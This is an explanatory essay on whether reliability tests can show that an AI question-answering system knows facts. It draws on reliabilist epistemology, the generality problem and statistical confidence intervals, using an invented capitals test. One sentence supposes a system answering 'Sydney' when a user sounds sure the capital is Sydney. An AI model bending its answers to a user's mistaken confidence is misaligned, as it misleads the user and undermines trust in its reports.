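# Certifying that an AI system knows facts through reliability tests

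## What knowing a fact requires, and the argument from reliability tests

Developers test question-answering AI systems by asking them many questions and counting the true answers. If a system does well over thousands of questions, on many subjects and in many wordings, people may conclude that it knows the facts it states. Assessing this inference takes both machine learning, which has methods for measuring how often a system is right, and epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is. On some epistemological accounts, being right often enough is a large part of knowing.

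Suppose someone asks a system for the capital of Australia, and it correctly answers "Canberra". Does the system know that Canberra is Australia's capital?

The truth of the answer does not settle the matter. A program that drew names at random from a list of Australian cities would also print "Canberra" now and then, and nobody would credit it with knowing anything about Australia. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, gives a human equivalent: a person who believes, for no good reason, that the number of stars in the universe is even, and who happens to be right. That person has a true belief and no knowledge. (Knowledge here means knowing that something is the case. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is a different matter, and so is knowing Canberra in the way its residents do.)

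### Justified true belief and the stopped clock

According to the best-known account, knowledge is justified true belief. This means a person knows that Canberra is Australia's capital if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Someone who read the fact in a good atlas meets all three conditions, but the lucky guesser has no justification for the belief.

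Philosophers often call this the traditional account, and some passages in Plato resemble it, but the tradition may be younger than the name suggests. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, traces the search for necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s. In a well-known version from 1956, A. J. Ayer wrote that a knower must have "the right to be sure".

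Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argues that the three conditions are not enough. The argument assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that a person who deduces a conclusion from a justified belief is justified in believing the conclusion too. In Gettier's example, Smith has applied for a job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and Smith, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. The conclusion is true, and Smith believes it with good grounds. But it is true because of the coins in Smith's own pocket, which Smith never counted, and Gettier takes it to be clear that Smith does not know it.

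The stopped clock is a simpler example of the same point. A person looks at a clock that shows 8:14 and comes to believe that it is 8:14, which is true, but the clock stopped long ago. The example comes from Bertrand Russell, who published it in 1948, according to Cambridge University Press' *Knowing what knowing is* (2018), but philosophers now count it among the "Gettier cases", in which a belief is justified and true but true by luck. Similarly, a printing error could scramble the capitals in an atlas and by chance leave Canberra next to Australia. A reader who trusts the atlas would then have a justified true belief that Canberra is Australia's capital, but most philosophers would deny that it is knowledge.

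According to Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, the problem with the stopped clock is that the method used to tell the time has no connection with the actual time. One check at 8:14 would not reveal this, because a working clock would show the same time. Checks at random times would reveal it, because a stopped twelve-hour clock shows the right minute during only two of the 1,440 minutes in a day. The scrambled atlas would likewise fail as soon as someone looked up France or Peru. Looking at many answers from a source, rather than one, seems to separate knowledge from luck, at least in easy cases like these.

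### Process reliabilism

Several philosophers built theories on that thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) lists the early ones. In a short piece published in 1931, after his death, Frank Ramsey held that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and obtained by a reliable process. In 1973 David Armstrong compared a belief that amounts to knowledge with a reading from a good thermometer.

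*What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) gave the version that shaped the later debate. Goldman observed that people regard beliefs as unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning or hasty generalization, which lead to error much of the time, and as justified when they come from perception, memory, good reasoning or introspection, which mostly lead to truth. He therefore proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. The proposal also fits differences of degree. Someone who got a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing that it was one than someone who caught a distant glimpse, and beliefs based on distant glimpses are wrong more often.

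Three details of the theory matter for machines.

Goldman uses "process" to mean a general procedure that turns inputs into beliefs. Only a type of procedure, not a single use of it, can have a success rate, such as yielding truth 80% of the time. So whether one belief is justified depends on how often the beliefs in a whole class are true. This raises the problem of choosing the class, since "answering questions", "answering questions about capitals" and "answering questions about Canberra" may have very different success rates.

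The required rate is also vague. Goldman did not expect a precise figure and thought perfection was clearly unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the rate must surely be well above one half.

Finally, Goldman treated processes that work on earlier beliefs separately, because even good reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions. Such a process needs only *conditional* reliability, meaning that it mostly yields true beliefs when its inputs are true. The resulting belief is justified only if the input beliefs were justified. By analogy, a system that answers "Canberra" by copying it from a retrieved document may be conditionally reliable and still give many false answers if the documents it retrieves are inaccurate.

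### Justification or knowledge

Goldman's 1979 theory is a reliabilist theory of justification, while Ramsey's was a reliabilist theory of knowledge. Suppose a system answers 98 of 100 questions about capitals correctly, and suppose its answers express beliefs. If 98% is reliable enough, a reliabilist about justification will count all 100 beliefs as justified, including the two false ones. A reliabilist about knowledge can't count those two as knowledge, because nobody can know something false. On a simple reliabilist theory of knowledge, the other 98 are all knowledge. On Goldman's theory they are all justified, but some may still not be knowledge, since Goldman wrote that a justified belief can "founder on some other requirement for knowing".

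The stopped clock shows how that could happen. Reading clocks is generally a reliable way to tell the time, so a person who reads 8:14 off the stopped one is justified in believing that it is 8:14, but does not know it. A reliabilist about knowledge can reply that the relevant process is reading *this* clock, which is very unreliable. The reply works here, but it requires a principle for deciding how narrowly to describe a process, and Goldman admitted he had no precise one. Other philosophers add a requirement besides the rate of success, such as the safety condition that the belief could not easily have been false.

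### Externalism and internalism

Reliabilism also changed what can justify a belief. On the older, internalist view, whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer's own mind. Beddor's example is Descartes, who looked for grounds for his beliefs from an armchair. Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified when the believer's total evidence supports it. Many present-day evidentialists are also internalists, because they take that evidence to consist of experiences the believer can inspect.

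Reliabilism is an externalist view. Whether vision is reliable depends on what the world is like, which a believer usually cannot find out by reflection. Two people could have exactly the same experiences, yet only one would have justified beliefs if the other lived in a world of constant mirages. Reliabilism also implies that a believer may be justified without being able to give any justification, as in Goldman's example of someone who once had compelling evidence for a belief and has since forgotten it.

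Laurence BonJour challenged this in 1980 with the case of Norman, who is perfectly reliable as a clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against having this power. One day Norman comes to believe, through clairvoyance alone, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thought Norman was clearly not justified in believing this, even though the belief came from a reliable process. A machine that produced true sentences but had no access to anything that supported them would be in much the same position.

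Goldman later developed one reliabilist answer, that people judge beliefs by a mental list of processes whose track records they approve of, and that clairvoyance is not on the list. This explains why Norman's belief seems unjustified, but it gives up the simple claim that reliability alone determines whether a belief is justified. The answer could also cover machines, since it seems that a long record of good test results could add a new process to the list.

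The dispute affects what a test could show. An internalist deciding whether the system knows Australia's capital has to ask what reasons are available to the system, and counting true answers does not reveal them. For an externalist, the count is directly relevant. But if reliability confers knowledge, the system had that knowledge before anyone ran a test, and the results are only evidence that it did.

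### Why machine knowledge looks testable

Reliabilism is hard to apply precisely to human beings. Nobody has measured how often a particular person correctly recalls capital cities under a thousand different conditions, and trying to would distort the results, because the person would remember earlier questions, get tired, and perhaps look up the answers overnight. With a machine, a tester can ask for Australia's capital a thousand times, each in a fresh session that keeps nothing from the previous ones. The tester can also change one word of the question and hold everything else fixed, provided that the operator does not alter the system in the meantime. Buijsman, a philosopher who studies which cases should count towards reliability, chose machine learning algorithms as the test case because very detailed information is available about how reliable they are.

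Statistics also seems to support the argument. Vandenburgh notes that if a person believes whatever an algorithm outputs, their chance of forming a true belief equals the algorithm's accuracy over the relevant situations. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a system's success rate on a test is an unbiased estimate of its success rate over a larger population of questions if testers draw the test questions at random from that population and nobody used them to build or select the system. Goldman's theory gives the tester some support, since it holds that beliefs based on random or varied samples are better justified than beliefs based on narrow ones.

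Three terms are easy to confuse when discussing such results. *Accuracy*, as a test score, is the share of a test's questions that a system answers correctly. *Reliability* is the proportion of a process's answers that are true over a stated range of cases, most of which no test will include. *Robustness* is how stable performance stays when a named condition changes, such as the wording of the question. Usage varies, and Grote and colleagues define accuracy as a probability over the whole population of cases. Still, a score on a fixed test differs from reliability for some purpose. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, draws on the older field of software reliability engineering to argue that testers should assess reliability for specified users and conditions of use, which a public benchmark score does not do.

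### The certification argument

The inference from good test results to knowledge needs six premises:

1. The system's answers express beliefs, or something that does the work of beliefs.
2. The testers have fixed a suitable range of cases over which to count true answers.
3. The measured rate of true answers over that range is high.
4. The rate stays high when the testers vary the conditions.
5. The rate holds when people put the system to real use.
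6. A true belief that a process of this kind produces is knowledge.

It follows that when the system correctly answers "Canberra", it knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia. This conclusion applies only to correct answers, because even a system with an excellent rate of correct answers will sometimes be wrong, and when it is wrong it does not know.

A critic can challenge each premise separately. Someone who accepts every test result may deny that the system believes anything, and may say that it contains the fact about Canberra only as an atlas does. Someone else may object that the testers asked about large countries and left out small island states. The measured rate may be too high because the testers asked too few questions or their answer key contains mistakes. The system may answer "Canberra" to a plain question but "Sydney" to a user who sounds sure that the capital is Sydney.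 The questions people ask in practice may also be vaguer or odder than the ones in the test. Vandenburgh reports that accuracy in use often falls below accuracy on curated test sets.

More testing can help establish the measured rate, its stability and its persistence in use, but testing alone cannot show that the answers express beliefs or that reliably produced true belief is knowledge. Both are philosophical claims, and the stopped clock example already gives a reason to doubt the second.

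A critic can accept all of the developers' figures and still deny that the system knows. Vandenburgh argues that this disagreement matters, at least for the people who use such systems. In a much-discussed legal example, a bus of unknown ownership causes a crash in a city where one company runs 80% of the buses. The company is probably responsible, but the 80% figure does not entitle a court to stop investigating and punish it. A common explanation is that closing an inquiry, or acting on its result, requires knowledge, not just a high probability. If that is right, a user whose only evidence is the system's good success rate may have reason to keep checking.

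## Choosing the cases over which reliability is counted

The second premise of the certification argument is that the testers have chosen a suitable range of cases over which to count true answers. Epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing these cases the generality problem, and they have argued for more than forty years about whether there is a principled way to do it.

### The generality problem

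Goldman recognized the problem in 1979, and Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, developed it into a major objection. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree close by, and forms the belief that there is a maple tree near the house. The belief is clearly justified, and reliabilists would say this is because a reliable process produced it. But as Goldman noted, only a type of process has a success rate, and Smith's belief came from many types at once. Smith formed it by sight, by judging a tree's species from the shape of its leaves, and by judging the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, in this case a pane of glass. Sight is fairly reliable, but identifying trees behind solid obstructions generally is not. Until reliabilists say which type matters, they can't use their theory to determine whether Smith's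 belief is justified.

The same thing happens with the answer "Canberra". Suppose testers ask a language model 10,000 questions and mark the answers, with these invented results:

| Type of process | Questions | True answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answering anything | 10,000 | 7,200 | 72% |
| The model answering geography questions | 1,000 | 880 | 88% |
| The model answering about capitals in English | 200 | 196 | 98% |
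| The same, where the capital is not the country's largest city | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| The model answering this one question, once | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Suppose also that a process must be right 95% of the time to count as reliable. The answer "Canberra" then came from a reliable process if the type is "answering about capitals in English", and from an unreliable one if the type is "answering geography questions". Both descriptions are accurate, and both rates come from the same test. More questions would make the rates more precise but would not show which one to use. Narrowing the type further can also lower the rate. All four wrong answers about capitals concerned countries like Australia, where another city is larger, so the rate for those countries alone is lower than the rate for all capitals.

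Types can be too narrow or too broad. A type with a single instance has a success rate of either 100% or 0%, so every true belief would count as reliably formed, however lucky it was. A type as broad as "answering anything" assigns the same reliability to the answer "Canberra" as to the model's worst guess about an obscure football match.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must pick types by a general principle, not case by case to match what people already think. The types it picks must have success rates that fit how well justified the beliefs are. And it must not bring in another theory of justification in disguise, for instance by recognizing only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence".

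Everyday categories, such as careful perception or guesswork, fail the first two conditions. A single belief fits several categories, and beliefs in the same category can differ greatly in quality. For example, a quick glance is enough to learn that there is a tree in the yard, but not how many leaves it has.

The philosopher William Alston drew on psychology to propose that only one function is at work when someone forms a belief, taking features of experience as inputs and giving beliefs as outputs. Conee and Feldman reply that many are at work together. Smith's response to the leaf fits a narrow function from that exact shape to "maple", and also a broad one from leaf shapes in general to the names of trees. Always choosing the narrowest function can make nonsensical reasoning count as reliable. Suppose Jones counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the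 tree is an elm because nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves with that many notches, the narrowest function is perfectly reliable. Looking inside a neural network would probably raise the same problem, since one computation can count as recalling a fact about Australia, completing a sentence about capitals, or predicting the next word.

### Which process, and which of its cases

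Even if it were settled that the process behind "Canberra" was "the model answering a question", a tester would still have to decide which instances of that process to count. The tester could count answers to the questions people have actually asked, to every question anyone could type, or only to questions that resemble the one about Australia.

Conee and Feldman treat choosing the cases as a separate task for reliabilists. For the sake of argument, they adopt Alston's answer that a type of belief-forming process is reliable if it would yield mostly truths over a wide range of situations that "we typically encounter". They note that it is unclear who "we" are and what is typical. Perception during space travel may be atypical now and common later, and people may be unusually perceptive in rare emergencies.

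The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes reliability as a frequency, which concerns what actually happens, from reliability as a propensity, which also concerns what would happen in other possible cases. A model that has answered only three questions, all correctly, has a perfect frequency but may have a poor propensity. *Beyond transparency* (2025), which defends a reliabilist account of when people are justified in believing an algorithm's output, favors propensity and follows Alston in counting over "an appropriate range of cases". Someone still has to decide which cases are appropriate, and there are far more possible cases than actual ones.

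### Buijsman's argument for a local range

In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) argues that the range should be local. In the main example, a user reads the output "dog" from an image classifier, a program that labels what is in a picture. The user cannot see the picture but believes, based on the output, that it contains a dog. The example concerns the user's belief rather than the machine's, but the question of which cases to count arises for both.

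The designers may report that the classifier was right more than 90% of the time on images they had set aside for testing. Those images are a small part of what it could receive. Its success rate could instead be counted over all possible inputs, but Buijsman argues that virtually every machine learning system is unreliable by that measure. A great many possible images are meaningless static, and most classifiers have no label for nonsense. Tiny changes to an image, sometimes to a single pixel, can turn a correct label into an absurd one. Changes in the world after training can also make a system unreliable.

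Classifiers have also failed on realistic images. Buijsman's main evidence comes from *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018), which tested Google's image classifier Inception-v3 on images made from 3D computer models of 20 vehicles and 10 street items, such as traffic lights. When the objects appeared from common viewpoints, the classifier labeled 83% of the images correctly. When the researchers rotated and moved the objects at random, it was right only 3.09% of the time for the median object. Buijsman reports this as 97% of vehicle poses misclassified, but the figure covers all 30 objects. Rotating an object by about eight degrees could be enough to make the classifier mislabel it. Training another classifier on random poses reduced its error rate on the same objects from 99.67% to 6.7%, but it still mislabeled 89.2% of images of new objects.

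These results are now out of date. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, 2024) found that most leading models of that time still did badly on unusual poses, but that Gemini 1.5 did very well, as did humans. Newer models have since replaced all of these. But Buijsman's point does not depend on how good current models are at vision. The same classifier was right 83% of the time over one range of cases and 3% over another, and neither figure alone is its reliability. The random poses included many that a driver will rarely see, such as upside-down buses.

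Buijsman argues from failures like these that if such systems are unreliable across the full range of possible inputs, but people can still get justified beliefs from them, then reliability over a smaller range must be what justifies those beliefs.

The argument depends heavily on the premise that people can get justified beliefs this way. Buijsman supports it with self-driving cars, which do rather well on highways, and with models that predict house prices better than people do when the houses resemble those in the training data. A skeptic could accept the failures and conclude that nobody is justified in believing these systems without checking. But the same reasoning might also rule out justified beliefs based on perception, which may in general be reliable only in certain settings. Some birds, for example, recognize mates by beak color alone, which works where the birds live but would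 fail in many other places.

### Narrower process types

An opponent of local ranges could narrow the process type instead. "Believing the classifier" may be unreliable, while "believing the classifier about vehicles seen from common viewpoints" is reliable over all its instances. This could give the same success rate as using a local range. Buijsman grants that this works in theory, but argues that the existing rules for choosing process types either do not produce such narrow types or produce useless ones.

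Juan Comesaña classifies a belief by its content together with the evidence for it. The user's only evidence that the picture contains a dog is the system's output, "dog", which is the same whether the picture is an ordinary snapshot or a deliberately altered image. Matheson (2015) argues in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* that Comesaña's rule fails anyway. Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson start from how people ordinarily describe the way someone formed a belief, which Jönsson also studied experimentally. Buijsman expects people to say that this user believes the picture contains a dog "because the AI says so", without mentioning viewpoints or lighting. Jack Lyons classifies processes by the steps and settings of the believer's own thinking, which are also the same for both kinds of picture when the user simply accepts every output.

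This argument is less convincing if the believer is the AI system. Buijsman replies that the system also follows the same steps for every input, which is fair for a simple image classifier. But some systems search the web to answer certain questions and answer others from what they learned in training, and a rule like Lyons's might well separate the two.

James Beebe's rule produces narrow types. It starts with processes that solve the same kind of problem by the same method, then divides them by any factor that changes the success rate. A factor F changes the success rate of a type T if P(true | T and F) ≠ P(true | T). For vision, good light would matter, but the day of the week would not. The relevant type for a belief is the broadest one that contains the belief and can't be divided further by any such factor.

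Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, proved that this rule, if it selects any type at all, makes reliability equivalent to truth. In the invented test, the model answered 98% of the questions about capitals correctly. Among the answers with the feature "is true", the success rate is 100%, which differs from 98%, so the rule requires dividing the type by that feature. The same division applies to any type that contains both true and false answers. The only types left have success rates of 100% or 0%, so the rule counts every true belief, including a lucky guess, as the product of a perfectly reliable process.

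One repair is to ban any factor that a person can identify only by checking whether the answers were true. Wesley Salmon had imposed this condition on the related problem of choosing the class that determines the probability of a single event. Dutant and Olsson argue that it does not fix Beebe's rule. Suppose Smith calls every tree with biggish leaves a maple. This is a bad method, but it does much better near maples, and the ban allows nearness to maples as a factor because it can be identified without checking Smith's answers. The repaired rule could therefore count Smith's belief as reliably formed just because Smith was standing near maples. Tolly (2019), in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, argues against a later version of the statistical approach.

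### Normal circumstances

Peter Graham leaves the process type broad but counts reliability only in normal circumstances, meaning those in which the process acquired its function of producing true beliefs. A bird's eyesight developed in certain surroundings, so we learn little about whether it works properly by testing it in a laboratory full of cardboard shapes.

Buijsman considers three ways of applying this to AI and finds problems with each. One is to count circumstances as normal if they resemble the training data, but this leaves out anything the people who assembled the data overlooked, such as stop signs with tape on them. Another is to count the circumstances the designers intended, but then the range depends on the designers' ambitions. The designers of the language model GPT-3 probably did not foresee many of the tasks it turned out to do well, and it would be odd if users were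 therefore unjustified in relying on it for those tasks.

The remaining option is the everyday sense of "normal". Buijsman's example is software that classified faces by gender. It was about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate for the group on which it did worst. The faces in both groups are normal in this sense, so a rate over all normal faces would hide both the software's high accuracy for white men and its poor performance for other people. The high accuracy was no accident, since the training images showed mostly white men, and the poor performance seems at least as important to anyone deciding whether to rely on the software.

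### Similar content and similar inputs

Buijsman's own proposal is to count only cases in which the belief has similar content to the one in question and the input is similar to the actual input.

Testers restrict the cases by content because a system may be good at recognizing hammers and bad at recognizing printers. They need to include both the cases where the system gives a particular answer and the cases where that answer would have been correct. A program that printed "Canberra" in reply to every question about capitals would score 100% on questions whose right answer is "Canberra". Testers would detect its failure only if they also counted the times it prints "Canberra" for France or Peru.

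For similarity of inputs, Buijsman suggests a distance measure of a kind that machine learning researchers already use:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here x and x′ are two inputs, and k runs over their features. The measure takes the difference between the inputs on each feature, divides it by MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of that feature in the data, and adds up the results. The division keeps features that vary widely from dominating the total. Suppose two loan applicants differ by 5 years in age and $4,000 in income, and the median absolute deviations are 10 years and $20,000. The distance between them is 5/10 + 4,000/20,000 = 0.7. The range would contain all plausible inputs within some maximum distance of the actual one. It would include a face with a slightly different nose but exclude a face with a third eye as implausible.

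The range of cases also has to be reasonably large, and the tester must not choose it by looking at where the system succeeds. Lyons gives the example of someone who adds numbers when asked to multiply them. This gives the right answer for 2 × 2, but a range containing only 2 × 2 would be absurd. Buijsman also requires that the system not be reliable by accident. A system trained on similar cases would meet this requirement, but Buijsman leaves a full account of it for later work.

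The proposal depends heavily on the choice of distance measure. Buijsman compares a white man's face mainly with the faces of other white men. That grouping is sensible, but comparing pixels might not produce it, since two photographs of the same man in different light can differ in almost every pixel. A person has to decide which features matter and how much difference is too much. Someone who already knows where the system fails could easily draw the boundary to make it look more reliable.

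Open-ended questions make this harder, because text has no obvious distance measure. For example, one of the closest questions in spelling to "What is the capital of Australia?" is "What is the capital of Austria?", which differs by two letters. The closest in meaning may be "Which city is Australia's seat of government?", which shares few words with the original. If questions count as similar when they invite a similar mistake, the closest might be one about the capital of Canada, which is also not the country's largest city. Each measure gives a different range of cases, and perhaps a different reliability rate.

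Similarity of content is no easier to define. Only one country has Canberra as its capital, so the tester has to widen the content to something like "this city is the capital of that country", but could just as well widen it to "this city is in that country". This choice is very close to the original generality problem. A long answer about the causes of a war contains dozens of claims, and the tester would have to separate them before looking for similar claims. A tester can still apply Buijsman's proposal to short factual questions by writing down a rule for what counts as similar, but the rule will depend on the tester's own judgment.

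### Is this a problem only for reliabilists?

Bishop (2009) argues in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* that every plausible theory of justification faces the same difficulty. Suppose you have overwhelming evidence that someone is highly reliable about US history, and they tell you that Lincoln was the sixteenth president. You are justified in believing it, and any theory of justification should explain why. The explanation seems to be that you know deferring to this person about US history is a reliable process. But in the same act, you may also be deferring to whoever is standing nearest to you, which is not a reliable way to learn history. An internalist needs a reason to choose the first description as much as a reliabilist does.

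Conee, in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that Bishop's examples pose no such problem for some theories, and Matheson argues that evidentialism avoids any parallel problem. Even if they are right, this is little help in certifying a machine. Demin and Frolov, in *Machines and Human Epistemology*, argue that without a satisfactory theory of what it is to understand meaning, reliability may be the only condition for knowledge that machines can meet, which would make the generality problem especially acute.

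Bishop's argument shows that the problem is widespread, but it does not settle which cases a tester should count. In another of Bishop's examples, Paula spends an afternoon balancing a checkbook, which involves a few thousand simple sums, and then forms absurdly optimistic beliefs about the future in the last five minutes before five o'clock. Paula defends these beliefs by saying that they came from a highly reliable process, forming beliefs between noon and five. With 3,000 correct sums and 20 false predictions, the success rate would be 99.3%. A tester could inflate a language model's success rate in the same way by adding easy questions to a set of hard ones.

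### The purpose of the test

A more practical reply is that the purpose of a test determines which cases it should cover. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines reliability as a system's ability to "consistently perform its intended function", which makes little sense until someone has stated the function. Grote and colleagues treat robustness similarly: the context determines which changes a system should withstand, and the seriousness of errors determines how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. If a school wants a program that answers pupils' questions in English about capital cities, the tester should count those questions and can ignore the model's results in chemistry.

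Mark Heller defends a related view in philosophy, that the context in which people call a process "reliable" determines which type of process they mean. Conee and Feldman object that most contexts don't determine this. Someone who says that Smith knows there is a maple outside may have no process in mind, or may have the wrong one. But they accept that context can be enough when the speaker has listed the options, as when the owner of an old car names three ways of starting it and then calls one of them reliable. A test designer can be at least as explicit as the car owner about which type is meant.

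The purpose has to be that of the people who will rely on the results, because the designers' intentions may be too ambitious or too modest. This is harder to apply to general-purpose systems, which have no single purpose. Even a clear purpose can show only which success rate is useful, and a reliabilist still has to explain why that rate determines whether the system knows. The same model could be reliable enough for a quiz but not for a foreign ministry, yet many people would find it strange if its answer "Canberra" were knowledge at the quiz but not at the ministry.

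### What a test designer must declare in advance

The designer should first specify what is being tested. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026) argues that the unit to assess is a language model together with the prompts, records, tools and checkers used for a particular task. A model that can look up capitals in a database is a different unit from the same model answering unaided, so a success rate for one may not apply to the other.

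The designer next needs a rule for which questions count, covering their subject, language and form. Anyone should be able to apply the rule without knowing which questions the model answers correctly. The designer should write it before seeing any results, because a range chosen afterwards could be as misleading as Paula's afternoon. If the rule relies on similarity, the designer should also say how to measure similarity and who will judge the doubtful cases.

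The designer also has to specify how much weight each kind of question gets. In the invented test, the model correctly answered all 160 questions about countries whose capital is their largest city, and 36 of the 40 about the rest. If every question counts equally, the rate is 98%. If half of the questions that matter to users concern countries like Australia, the same answers give a rate of 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 90% = 95%.

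Overall rates can hide weak groups, as they would for the gender classifier, so the designer should name the groups that will get separate results. Mark Wunderlich has proposed something similar in epistemology, where a belief's justification would depend on a list of success rates, one for each type of process, instead of a single rate. Finally, the designer should state what rate the purpose requires, given how serious errors would be.

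For the capitals test, a declaration might specify one version of the model without web access and one English question for each of 200 countries and territories, all weighted equally. It might also specify a separate result for places whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia, and a required rate of 95% both overall and in that group. The model in the example would pass overall with 98% but fail in that group with 90%.

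## Estimating reliability from a limited number of test questions

The third premise of the certification argument is that the system has a high true rate of correct answers over the range of questions the testers have fixed. Testers can rarely measure this rate directly, because most ranges contain far more questions than anyone could ask, so they estimate it from a sample.

In the invented capitals test, the model answered 196 of 200 questions correctly. If the range consists of exactly those 200 questions, the rate over the range is 98%, and the only remaining uncertainty is variation between repeated runs. If the 200 are a sample from a larger range, such as every question that pupils might ask about capitals, the true rate could be higher or lower. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the rate on the test questions *benchmark accuracy*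 and the rate over the larger range *generalized accuracy*. Evaluators often report a single figure without saying which they mean, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### Random draws and the binomial model

Statistics can limit the error of the estimate if the testers draw their questions independently and at random from the range. Each answer is then like the toss of a weighted coin that lands on "correct" with probability p, the true rate. The probability of getting exactly k correct answers to n questions is

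P(k correct) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. This is the binomial distribution.

The testers know k and n and want to know p, so they look for values of p that would make their result unsurprising. If the model's true rate were 90%, it would answer 196 or more of the 200 questions correctly in fewer than one in 100,000 tests, so the testers can dismiss that value. If the true rate were 95%, it would do so in about 2.6% of tests, which is unlikely but possible.

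### The Clopper-Pearson interval

In 1934 the statisticians C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson turned this reasoning into an interval. The testers choose an error allowance α, which is 5% for 95% confidence, and split it in half. The lower limit is the value of p at which the observed result or a better one would have probability α/2. The upper limit is the value at which the observed result or a worse one would have probability α/2. The formulas are

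lower limit = B(α/2; k, n − k + 1)

upper limit = B(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k)

B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b, the value below which a share q of the distribution lies. If k = 0, the lower limit is 0, and if k = n, the upper limit is 1. *RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on improving the marking rubrics of AI graders, points out that the beta distribution is only a way to calculate the limits. Using it does not commit the testers to any prior opinion about the rate.

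For 196 correct answers out of 200, the lower limit is B(0.025; 196, 5) = 94.96% and the upper limit is B(0.975; 197, 4) = 99.45%. The declaration for the capitals test required a rate of 95%, so although the model scored 98%, the testers can't quite rule out a true rate just below the requirement. If they care only about the minimum, they can put the whole 5% error allowance at the lower end. This raises the lower limit to about 95.5%, and the model passes. Because this choice determines whether the model passes here, they should make it before they see the results.

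The test had only 40 questions about countries like Australia, of which the model answered 36 correctly. The interval for this group is 76.3% to 97.2%, so the test provides very little information about the model's reliability on these countries. More questions would narrow the intervals, but slowly. Ten times as many would make the overall interval a little under a third as wide, running from about 97.3% to 98.6% if the model answered 1,960 out of 2,000 correctly.

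The "95%" means that if testers repeated the whole procedure many times, drawing new questions each time, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. This does not mean that any particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it, since that probability also depends on how plausible different rates were beforehand. As Grote and colleagues explain, the guarantee holds only before the testers draw the sample. Once they have drawn it, they may have an unrepresentative set of questions without knowing it.

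Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, compared several methods of calculating intervals on 80,000 simulated sets of test results, with between 3 and 100 questions each. With 100 questions, the "95%" intervals from the usual textbook method, which approximates the binomial distribution with a bell curve, contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a system answers everything correctly, that method gives an interval of zero width, which implies there is no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a Bayesian one, because Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider than they need to be. But for a certificate, an interval that is too wide does less harm than one that is too narrow.

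### Perfect scores and the rule of three

If a system makes no mistakes at all, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. A system with error rate e answers n questions in a row correctly with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for e gives approximately

e ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n correct answers and no errors, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. So 300 perfect answers support "under 1%", and 3,000 support "under 0.1%". To support "under one in a million", the system would have to answer about three million questions without a mistake.

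If the system makes one mistake, the testers need about 470 questions instead of 300 to support "under 1%." They have to choose the number in advance. If they plan to ask 300 and go on to 470 only when they see a mistake, they give the system a second chance to pass, and their real confidence is lower than 95%.

These numbers are fairly encouraging for a process reliabilist, who does not require perfection, since a few hundred well-chosen questions can show that a system answers correctly more than 95% of the time. Showing that a system almost never errs is much harder. Some uses require this, because a system with a 1% error rate that answers a billion questions gives ten million false answers.

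### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Software engineers faced this limit long before language models existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation for certain equipment in civil aircraft. They asked what a tester can conclude if a program runs for some time without failing, the best result that testing can give.

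They took a Bayesian approach, which starts from the observer's prior beliefs and updates them on the evidence. For an observer who begins with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a program will run for a further time t, after running for t₀ without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. An observer must therefore watch the program run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of running for another billion. Roughly the same is true of test questions. If an observer initially considers every rate of correct answers equally likely, then after 300 correct answers in a row, the chance that the next 300 will all be correct is only about 50%.

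An observer who starts out more confident needs less testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from the starting belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the goal is a median time to failure of a million hours, and testers who can run only a thousand hours of tests would essentially have to believe the system meets that goal before they begin. Other evidence, such as a good development process or mathematical proofs about a design, can justify some prior confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even a combination of such evidence fell short of the strictest requirements.

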